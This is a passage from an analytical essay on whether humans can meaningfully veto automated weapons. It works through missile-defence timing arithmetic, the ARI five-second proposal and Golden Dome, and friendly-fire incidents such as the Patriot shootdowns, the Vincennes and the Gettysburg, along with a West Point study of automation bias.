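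The information also has to come from somewhere other than the machine. In Douer and Meyer's model, people contribute most when they know something the machine doesn't. A House bill from July 2026 would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In a case like Minab, this would help only if the other source were newer than the file the recommendation was based on.

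Operators with a "reject" button formally have the power to refuse, but they lose it in practice if superiors count approvals and question every rejection. An armed force could test whether the power is real by secretly adding known false targets to the queue and counting how many the operators reject.

None of this fits into a six-second engagement. Van Diggelen and colleagues, like Devitt, want people to make as many of the moral decisions as possible beforehand and to reserve real-time control for last-minute changes. How much this leaves to the machine depends on how precise its orders are. A torpedo fired at a chosen ship only carries out a decision that a person has already made. An unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise whatever it classes as a threat has to interpret that order itself. A ship's gun in automatic mode is closer to that vessel than to the torpedo.

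The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, asks for limits on the duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's operation, as well as supervision and a way to switch it off. A captain might study how the gun's computer makes mistakes, check that no civilian flights are due, and then switch to automatic for ten minutes. That captain has had the power to refuse, as the lieutenant at the stop button did, but also the time and information that the lieutenant lacked.

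## Is there time for a person to step in?

The four views disagree on four points: whether a person has time to step in, whether people overrule machines in the right cases, whether machines block people in the right cases, and what law and policy require. Time comes first because each view assumes something about it. Human-centred automation gives a person final authority, which does little good if the veto window closes before anyone can react. Situation-adaptive autonomy lets the machine decide only once there is no time left for a person to do so. A one-way veto needs a person to order the shot while a shot is still possible. Supporters of meaningful human control want the person to have enough time to think as well as react.

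### A missile coming over the horizon

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is quite close. The distance at which the radar can first see it is roughly:

horizon in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

Both heights are in metres, and the factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere bending radar waves slightly downwards. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km.

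The other inputs here are illustrative. Suppose the ship wants to hit the missile 8 km away, the radar and computer take 8 seconds to detect and classify it, and the interceptor takes 10 seconds to reach it. The missile covers 19.6 km between appearing and meeting the interceptor, and the veto window is whatever time remains:

window = 19.6 km ÷ missile speed − 8 s − 10 s

| Missile speed | Time to cover 19.6 km | Veto window |
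|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 65 s | About 47 s |
| 500 m/s | 39 s | About 21 s |
| 700 m/s | 28 s | About 10 s |
| 900 m/s | 22 s | Under 4 s |
| 1,100 m/s | 18 s | None |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the window to about a twelfth, because the radar and the interceptor still need their 18 seconds.

The ship can gain time by detecting the missile earlier or intercepting it closer in. An aircraft with a radar 1,000 metres up could detect the same missile from about 140 km, which would extend the window for the 900 m/s missile to around two minutes. If the ship instead waited to intercept at 2 km, with a weapon that took 3 seconds to get there, the crew would have about 17 seconds, but probably no second shot if the first one missed.

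If the crew can abort an interceptor in flight, as with Patriot, they have up to 10 more seconds to step in. A mistake they catch in that time wastes one interceptor but kills no one.

### How long people need

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how quickly people take in a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road from the driver's seat of a self-driving car. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked which were going faster or slower than their own.

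People counted the cars about as well after 7 seconds as after 20. They judged the cars' positions about as well after 12 seconds as after 20, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

*Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) reviews simulator studies that give a similar range. In one, few drivers got safely past a hazard with 2 seconds' notice, but they did considerably better with 5 or 8 seconds. In another, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they were already driving. The paper also cites research suggesting that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds.

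Drivers are an imperfect comparison for a missile crew. A trained operator already watching the screen should be faster than a driver looking up from a game. The radar also measures speed directly, and the participants took longest to judge speed.

But the operator has a harder question to answer than a driver, who has to work out where the other cars are but already knows they are cars. To tell a missile from a jet with a dead radio, an operator may have to ask another ship or check a flight plan, which could take minutes. The participants were also young people at an engineering university who knew a test was coming, while a sailor may be hours into a quiet watch. Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time people need, and they decline to recommend a single figure because busier scenes take longer.

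Better displays can save some of those seconds. Cowen and Williams want consoles to bring together the information relevant to each task, so operators don't have to collect it from separate sources. They argue that no amount of training can make up for a confusing display.

An operator with 47 seconds can probably understand the scene and may be able to make one quick call. Four seconds is probably too short for either.

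### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. Time-critical defences would be exempt.

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, relies mainly on driving research because there is little on weapon operators. It concludes that people can't build even minimal awareness in under three seconds and gain little after seven. That is a generous reading of the research, since in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, seven seconds was enough to count the cars but not to place them as accurately as participants could with more time, let alone judge their speeds.

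The group also argues that waiting becomes harmful after about ten seconds, citing research in which position updates that arrived ten seconds late made it harder to tell friend from foe. The harm in that research came from old data, so it doesn't show that ten seconds of thought with live data would be as harmful.

The exemption is sensible. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds, and a five-second pause would let a 900 m/s missile come 4.5 km closer to a ship. But the exemption means the rule does not apply where time is shortest. The crew facing the 900 m/s missile has under four seconds and would need the exemption, while the crew facing the 300 m/s missile already has 47 seconds, so a guarantee of five does not help them. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the time for supervising Aegis and Patriot is in the low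 single digits of seconds, which is also below its own five-second minimum.

The exemption covers weapons that engage "inbound munitions rather than people or platforms", so it has the same weakness as Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive systems. If the machine misclassified a friendly jet as a munition, the jet would lose the protection of the five seconds.

The rule would matter more for attacks that nobody needs to rush. The group imagines a naval intelligence officer whose console shows, with 94% confidence, that a fast attack boat is closing on a carrier group. She approves the strike without time to ask why the system is 6% unsure. At 50 knots, the boat would cover about 130 metres in five seconds and 1.5 km in a minute, so unless it was already very close, she could have had a minute to ask.

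Five seconds is therefore a very low minimum for the cases it covers. The group replies that armed forces can always require more, though a legal minimum may become the usual practice. The best argument for the rule may be that a commander would need an exemption or a waiver to take the person out of the decision, so the arrival of a faster machine would not be enough.

### Many tracks, one operator

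If twelve missiles flying at 300 m/s cross the horizon together, one operator has the same 47 seconds for all of them, or about four seconds each. That is roughly the time available for a single missile at 900 m/s. An operator who needed seven seconds per track would get through six and leave the other six to the machine. Lu and colleagues cite a 1988 finding that people can follow up to five moving objects at once.

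More operators would help if they could divide the tracks without confusion. A veto that applied to a whole group, such as an order to hold fire on everything coming from the direction of a friendly airfield, would also help because one decision would cover many tracks. However, it would also protect any missile coming from that direction.

The computer could instead refer only the doubtful tracks to the operator. If ten of the twelve were plainly missiles, the operator could spend about 23 seconds on each of the other two. This works only if the computer can detect when its classification is likely to be wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, while a machine-learning system can assign high confidence to a wrong answer in situations unlike its training data, without any sign of error. The computer would not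 refer a track misclassified in this way to the operator.

An attacker can also use cheap decoys to take up the operator's attention. If the operator needs seven seconds to dismiss one, the window is seven seconds shorter, even if the ship never fires at the decoy.

### When the link fails

An operator who can't communicate with a weapon can't veto its strike, however long the flight. In Ukraine, where both sides jam drones' radio links, developers have fitted some attack drones with terminal guidance, software that keeps steering towards a chosen target after the link drops. A drone flying at 30 metres a second that loses its link 3 km from the target still has 100 seconds to fly. That would be plenty of time for a person to notice a bus pulling up beside the target, but nobody can send the drone a command to abort.

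Having time for a person to step in matters more when the drone's software can switch targets on its own. A drone that can only follow the vehicle its operator picked is like a torpedo fired at a chosen ship, but one that can lose that vehicle and lock on to another may attack something that no person chose.

Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a drone that needs constant orders is useless once an enemy jams it. The group adds that the risk of unintended attacks and escalation is also highest when communications are lost, since people cannot call the weapon back.

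A one-way machine veto, such as a check for a red cross or a bus, runs on board the weapon, so it keeps working when the radio fails and a remote operator can't step in. Jamming is much less of a threat to the human veto on a warship, because the crew and the gun are on the same ship.

### Golden Dome's dial

Golden Dome is a missile defence system that the United States is building to protect its territory. Its first capabilities are due in summer 2028. It is meant to combine existing defences such as Patriot and Aegis with new sensors and interceptors, including some in orbit.

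In August 2026, Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, said that operators would choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", and would move towards full automation as the fight sped up (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes him as saying on September 14 that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime.

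Other official statements suggest different degrees of human control. In February, a programme official said that AI would help "rapidly present options to decision-makers" (Breaking Defense, *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, 2026). This sounds like an approval rule. In June, Hegseth announced a test in which a system had "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" incoming threats, according to Defense Daily. That wording would suit either a veto rule or a system with no person involved. In written testimony to the Senate, Guetlein promised that the shield would "expand decision space" but did not say who would approve a launch (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, 2026).

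People outside the government have been more definite. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that defending the country against massed missiles requires command systems that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told Defense One (2025) that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", supervising the system while it recommends intercepts.

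Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, complain that Guetlein's account "describes a slider without deciding who moves it". They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated and what happens if an enemy learns what moves the slider.

Requiring human approval suits peacetime, when almost every alarm is false. But a surprise attack also begins in peacetime, when the system is on its slowest setting. Someone then has to decide to switch to a faster one, and that decision uses up part of the time available for a veto.

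People could have very little time to step in when the interceptors are in orbit, because these can hit a rising missile only while its engine is burning. As an invented example, suppose the engine burns for 180 seconds, the sensors need 45 seconds to plot the missile's course and the interceptor needs 110 seconds to reach it. People would then have 25 seconds to recognise an attack, turn the dial and approve a shot, possibly against hundreds of missiles at once. Gopalaswamy and Dant conclude that people would not have time to decide on each shot.

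Missiles that get past the orbital layer stay in flight for many more minutes, so the later layers could keep an approval rule for longer. If each layer had its own setting, instead of one setting for the whole shield, the commander could automate the orbital layer and still require approval at the others.

A false alarm in the orbital layer could also be very serious, since a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew looks much like a missile in its first minutes. Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend following Israel's Home Front Command, which can issue a public warning within seconds of a radar detection with no person involved, because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The rehearsal is well worth copying, but letting an orbital system act without a person is harder to justify, because a false interception could destroy another country's rocket,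 whereas a false siren sends people to a shelter.

Some of the delay in responding to a threat to a satellite comes from the chain of command. The Space Review argues that a person on Earth can't see the threat, work out its path, get approval and send a command before it is too late. A radio signal can reach a satellite in low orbit within milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from people looking, calculating and asking permission. A government could shorten it by letting one duty officer decide.

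### When waiting costs something

Armed forces often justify automation by the need for speed, but the consequences of a delay differ greatly between missions. The times for ships in this table come from the illustrative example above.

| Mission | Time for a person to decide | What happens if the decision is late |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle destroying an incoming rocket | None | The rocket hits the vehicle |
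| Ship facing one missile at 900 m/s | Under 4 seconds | The ship loses its shot at 8 km and may be hit |
| Ship facing twelve missiles at 300 m/s | About 4 seconds each | Some missiles may get through |
| Ship facing one missile at 300 m/s | About 47 seconds | Nothing is lost until the window closes |
| Carrier group watching a distant fast boat | A minute or more | The boat gets about 1.5 km closer each minute |
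| Planned strike on a building | Hours or days | The target may leave, or civilians may arrive |

Speed is a good reason for a veto rule or full automation in the first three rows, though a crew may still be able to choose when to switch the automation on. It is a poor reason in the last three, where an approval rule has little downside. Cowen and Williams make a similar distinction. They prefer an approval rule because it keeps the operator engaged, but make an exception when there is almost no time left.

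The time a person has to step in can change quickly even for the same weapon, so a rule that sorted weapons by type would not account for it. A ship facing one slow missile has time for an approval rule, but no longer does when eleven more appear.

More time doesn't help if nobody can identify the object or nobody has the authority to act. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that no interceptor was fired, and the attack drone killed three soldiers. They also describe drones flying over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Staff at the base detected the drones but could not establish their purpose, and nobody there had the authority to stop them.

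## Do people overrule machines in the right cases?

Having time to overrule a machine helps only if people overrule it in the right cases. Psychologists distinguish two tendencies that interfere with this judgment. Automation bias, which worries Sharkey, is relying on a machine too much, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its output more than its accuracy warrants. Some military accidents look like one or the other, but several fit neither well.

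### The two Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado bomber returning to base. The system classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, so the battery seemed to be the target. The rules of engagement let crews fire in self-defence, and this crew fired, killing both airmen.

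British investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. A minute is a long time in air defence, but Hawley, who later studied the shootdowns for the Army, writes that the Army had wanted its crews to trust the system without question.

Commanders then tried to add a safeguard by having units keep their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look at each target before firing.

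On April 2, a Patriot unit's system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only meant to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker, which guided its final approach, picked up a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

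Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different version. In a summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it said that operators at two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre then ordered two missiles fired. An order to get ready could easily have become an order to launch in a short official summary. The two accounts of what the radars were tracking are harder to reconcile. In both versions, though, people at several posts believed there was an incoming missile, and nobody stopped the engagement.

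The second shootdown is more worrying for supporters of a human veto, because a person can't use a veto reliably without knowing which mode the machine is in. The Tornado's attackers accepted a wrong classification, a mistake that better training might have prevented. In the second case, the tactical director wanted to keep the decision open but accidentally let the machine make it.

The director could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board decided that the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight bias. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

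### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Hawley thought Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army complacent. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft even then, the Army went on to use less experienced crews and train them less, and much of the remaining training consisted of rote drills. A crew that has practised only the standard response will tend to give it even to a false alarm.

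Operators also had to stay alert through long periods when nothing happened. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. In his experience, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew operates as a fully automated one, whatever the official rules require.

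The Army has since accepted that the system can be wrong. It increased oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported that, as of 2017, crews testing new Patriot software still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when the test departed from its script. The Army also moved people out of these jobs before they became truly proficient.

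Too little trust in a machine can also be dangerous. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every shot needed the Air Force's specific approval, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. The decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it did no harm only because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

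### The Vincennes and the Stark

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but sailors reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

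The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the right data and that the crew had misread it. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew interpreted the data.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the Vincennes as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. It says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. That overstates what Aegis did. Aegis supplied a correct altitude and a correct code, but it didn't tell the crew that the aircraft was an airliner. Sailors had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Misreading a number under stress is a different mistake from distrusting the machine that supplied it, and it may need a different remedy, such as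 a display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. He also cites the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. An operator's apparent misjudgement can therefore result from design decisions made years earlier.

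USS Stark had the opposite problem. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet approached the frigate in the Persian Gulf. The crew tracked the jet but didn't expect an attack, because Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States. The jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles, which killed 37 sailors. The Stark carried a Phalanx gun that could have engaged the missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby and never fired at them.

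Leaving the gun on standby in effect vetoed every shot it might have taken. This protected friendly and neutral aircraft, and on most days there would have been nothing else to shoot at. But it also made the ship's last defence depend on somebody recognising the danger in time. A year later, American captains in the Gulf had good reason to fear waiting too long, and the captain of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake when he shot down an airliner.

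### Petrov's false alarm

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* opens with the best-known example of a person rightly overruling a military warning system. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported four more. The warning was more believable because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation.

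Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was responsible for telling his superiors whether an attack was under way, but he could not launch anything himself. He reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed an attack. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

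Petrov's decision was right, and he had good reasons that Oko's software did not take into account, though he later said he hadn't been certain. He also had minutes rather than seconds to decide. But we can learn little from one correct veto about how well people distinguish false alarms from real ones. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same perfect record.

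### The Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, American jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after strikes in Yemen. Houthi forces had responded by firing drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's group. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which directed the group's air defence, mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired an interceptor at each. The first interceptor destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

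Two systems should have marked the two jets as friendly: identification friend or foe (IFF), which queries an aircraft's transponder, and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been unreliable for weeks. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF system wasn't working.

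This resembles automation bias, but the crew took the lack of a warning as evidence rather than believing a false alarm from the computer. They relied on two systems that would normally have warned them not to fire, and investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that both were working. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* (2025) summarises the report as faulting the sailors for poor training and relying too much on technology.

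A person ordered both shots, which is more human involvement than a veto rule requires. The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" in a passage quoted by Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

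Several people came close to stopping the firing. The group's lawyer noticed that a supposed missile was showing as a friendly track. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the group's battle watch captain didn't order a hold or a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing, Air Force Times reports. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, according to The War Zone.

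The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites as a cause a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for insistently speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. This was partly because the people involved had hardly worked together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Adding more people who could object didn't help much when they were unsure what was happening or who should object.

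Accounts differ on why the second interceptor missed. The Associated Press reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that it was deactivated. The aircrew said they saw its motor burn out before it passed behind them and went into the water, which neither confirms nor rules out deactivation. If the ship did deactivate it, a human veto worked after launch and may have saved two people.

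The Navy has since introduced 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships. Because of these faults, even a crew with faultless judgement would have been working from inaccurate information.

### Friendly fire in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran has produced at least two more incidents. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March. On December 4, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Its pilot ejected and survived.

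As of December 6, the American military was still investigating the F-16 case. Neither incident can count as evidence for or against human vetoes until investigators establish what the displays showed, whether the weapons were in an automatic mode, and whether anyone tried to stop the shots.

The older incidents are clearer:

| Incident | What the machine showed | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
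| Petrov, 1983 | Missiles that did not exist | Reported a false alarm | No harm |
| Stark, 1987 | An approaching Iraqi jet | Left the gun on standby | 37 sailors killed |
| Vincennes, 1988 | An airliner's correct altitude and code | Misread the data and fired | 290 people killed |
| Tornado, 2003 | A jet wrongly classed as a missile | Accepted the classification and fired | Two airmen killed |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A missile that did not exist | Readied a launcher, which fired | One pilot killed |
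| Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly jets marked "unknown" | Took them for missiles and fired | One jet lost, crew survived |

Only Petrov, the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the tactical director faced a machine reporting a threat that did not exist. Of the three, only Petrov rejected the report. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, people made the mistaken judgement themselves, so the power to stop a machine would not have prevented the shootdowns.

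### Cadets and a seven-second look

An experiment has an advantage over an accident inquiry because the researchers choose in advance when the machine will be wrong. In the closest recent experiment to this problem, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025.

Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or enemy. The answer depended on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and with parts of the aircraft obscured.

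In most rounds, the cadets gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In the rest, they received no advice. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022.

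| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, all conditions | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

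The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues call the cadets better calibrated because the cadets considered how well tested the adviser was. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser as for the less tested one, while the public switched about equally often for both. This is encouraging because operators should trust a proven system more than an experimental one. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

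The public also had more reason to take advice, because their practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between two answers. But a gap remained after a statistical model adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. The model predicted that cadets would follow about 8% of the wrong advice and the public about 18%.

### How much aversion the experiment found

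The figures for rejected advice look alarming. Kahn and colleagues conclude that in both groups, algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias.

The number of trials casts doubt on this. The paper describes the analysis as covering easier rounds in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis includes 516 cadet trials, and the cadets received AI advice of any kind in only about 519 of their easier rounds. The public's figures are similarly close, at 1,592 trials and about 1,580 easier rounds with advice. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, it would count a cadet as averse to algorithms for keeping a correct answer that matched the AI's advice.

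Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they trusted themselves, rather than because they distrusted the advice. The automation bias figures are more reliable because participants counted as biased only if they changed an answer to match wrong advice.

There are other reasons not to apply these results directly to a missile crew. The cadets took a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. No lives depended on their answers, and they hadn't been watching a quiet screen for ten hours. They also took the test three years after the public did, and in that time many people had begun using chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the task, but the gap in trust between the cadets and the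 public could still partly reflect the passage of time.

A seven-second limit is short enough to be relevant to air defence. However, the paper describes it as part of the task of identifying the aircraft and doesn't mention a deadline for reconsidering after the machine's advice. The participants also made up their own minds before getting that advice, while an operator at a defence console often sees the machine's classification first.

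Most importantly, participants who did nothing kept their own answer, whereas an operator with a veto accepts the machine's answer by doing nothing. People who are slow, unsure or reluctant to change course would therefore look averse to algorithms in the experiment but biased towards them in a control room. This makes the cadets' resistance to wrong advice weak evidence that they would press a stop button.

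The experiment couldn't test what happened on the Gettysburg either. It measured whether people followed bad advice, but not whether they failed to act because a system gave no warning.

### Training and better machines

The larger study by Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with somewhat more tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The cadets had much more background in AI than the comparison group, which fits this pattern. But Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to attend West Point, so they can't show that its training caused the difference. Cadets may have been more careful before they arrived.

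Mary Cummings warned in 2004 that software for time-critical decisions, such as redirecting a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, could encourage automation bias. In 2007, Ericka Rovira and two colleagues tested volunteers on a simulated targeting task with an aid that was sometimes wrong. A reliable aid made them faster. When the aid was wrong, they did worse if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information, particularly if the aid was usually right.

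A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly reports that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People are therefore least prepared for the rare mistakes of a very accurate machine, which is a problem if a human veto is supposed to catch them.

A more accurate machine can be safer even if it makes its operators more complacent. In an invented example, a machine is wrong in 10% of its outputs and its operators catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of its outputs are uncaught errors. An improved version is wrong in only 1% of its outputs. Its operators catch just 20% of those errors, but uncaught errors still fall to 0.8% of outputs, a fifth of the earlier rate.

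Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that automation bias and short deadlines systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The Patriot shootdowns support this. But the cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, so rubber-stamping isn't inevitable even when people have only seconds to look. The cadets had an easier job, though, and nobody has shown that they would be as cautious during a missile raid.

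### What a veto is worth

Suppose that a machine proposes 100 shots and that:

- f is the share of the proposed shots aimed at something harmless
- w is the chance that the operator vetoes a wrongful shot
- r is the chance that the operator vetoes a justified shot

The operator then stops 100 × f × w wrongful shots and lets 100 × (1 − f) × r real threats through.

The next table uses invented figures for a fairly good operator, who vetoes 60% of wrongful shots and 5% of justified ones. It assumes that any shot the operator allows will hit, and that no other defence will stop a threat the operator lets through.

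| Harmless targets per 100 proposed shots | Wrongful shots stopped | Real threats let through | The veto does more good than harm if a missed threat is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (quiet airspace) | 54 | 0.5 | less than 108 times as bad as a wrongful shot |
| 10 (mixed traffic) | 6 | 4.5 | less than 1.3 times as bad |
| 1 (heavy raid) | 0.6 | about 5 | less than 0.12 times as bad |

In every row, the operator is equally skilled and 12 times as likely to veto a wrongful shot as a justified one. Yet the veto is extremely valuable in quiet airspace and usually harmful in a heavy raid, where it is worth having only if a wrongful shot is more than eight times as bad as a missed missile.

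Operators still need to be able to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose that an operator can't, and vetoes 30% of both. In quiet airspace, this would stop 27 of 90 wrongful shots and let three of ten real threats through. A record can look this good without skill, because switching the weapon off would achieve the same nine-to-one ratio, stopping all 90 wrongful shots and letting all ten threats through. This operator is therefore unnecessary, since the crew should turn the weapon off if that trade is worth making and leave the machine alone if it isn't.

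A person's judgement adds something only if people overrule wrong outputs at a higher rate (w) than right ones (r). How much higher w has to be depends on the share of false alarms and on how bad each mistake would be. The Air Force's restrictions after the second Patriot shootdown amounted to a veto on nearly everything, which would have been a good policy when most aircraft were friendly but a terrible one under missile attack.

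The calculation covers only shots that the machine proposes. It leaves out the benefit of an operator noticing a missile that the machine missed, and the harm of a person wrongly firing on their own initiative, as happened on the Vincennes.

### Why shootdowns can't supply the rates

It is hard to estimate w and r from the historical record because inquiries mostly begin after something has gone wrong. If one crew vetoes 98 of 100 false alarms and another vetoes neither of the two it receives, both shoot down two friendly aircraft. The two inquiries might describe the same confusion and misplaced trust, although the first crew caught 98% of its machine's errors and the second caught none.

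Hawley reports that two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 war were against friendly aircraft. This is the closest thing to a rate in the Patriot record, but it measures only the share of shots that were wrongful. It leaves out false alarms on which crews held fire, so we can't use it to determine how often they used their veto well.

Correct vetoes can also stay hidden. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet that night but didn't fire at it, which emerged because investigators were examining the shots at the other two. If the crew had held fire on all three, there might have been no public report.

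Wrong vetoes are also hard to count because they don't always cause harm that can be traced to them. If an operator stops a shot at a real missile, another battery may destroy it, or it may land in an empty field. If the missile does hit something, investigators may find several other causes. The record therefore contains more information about wrongful shots than about how often people overrule machines that are right.

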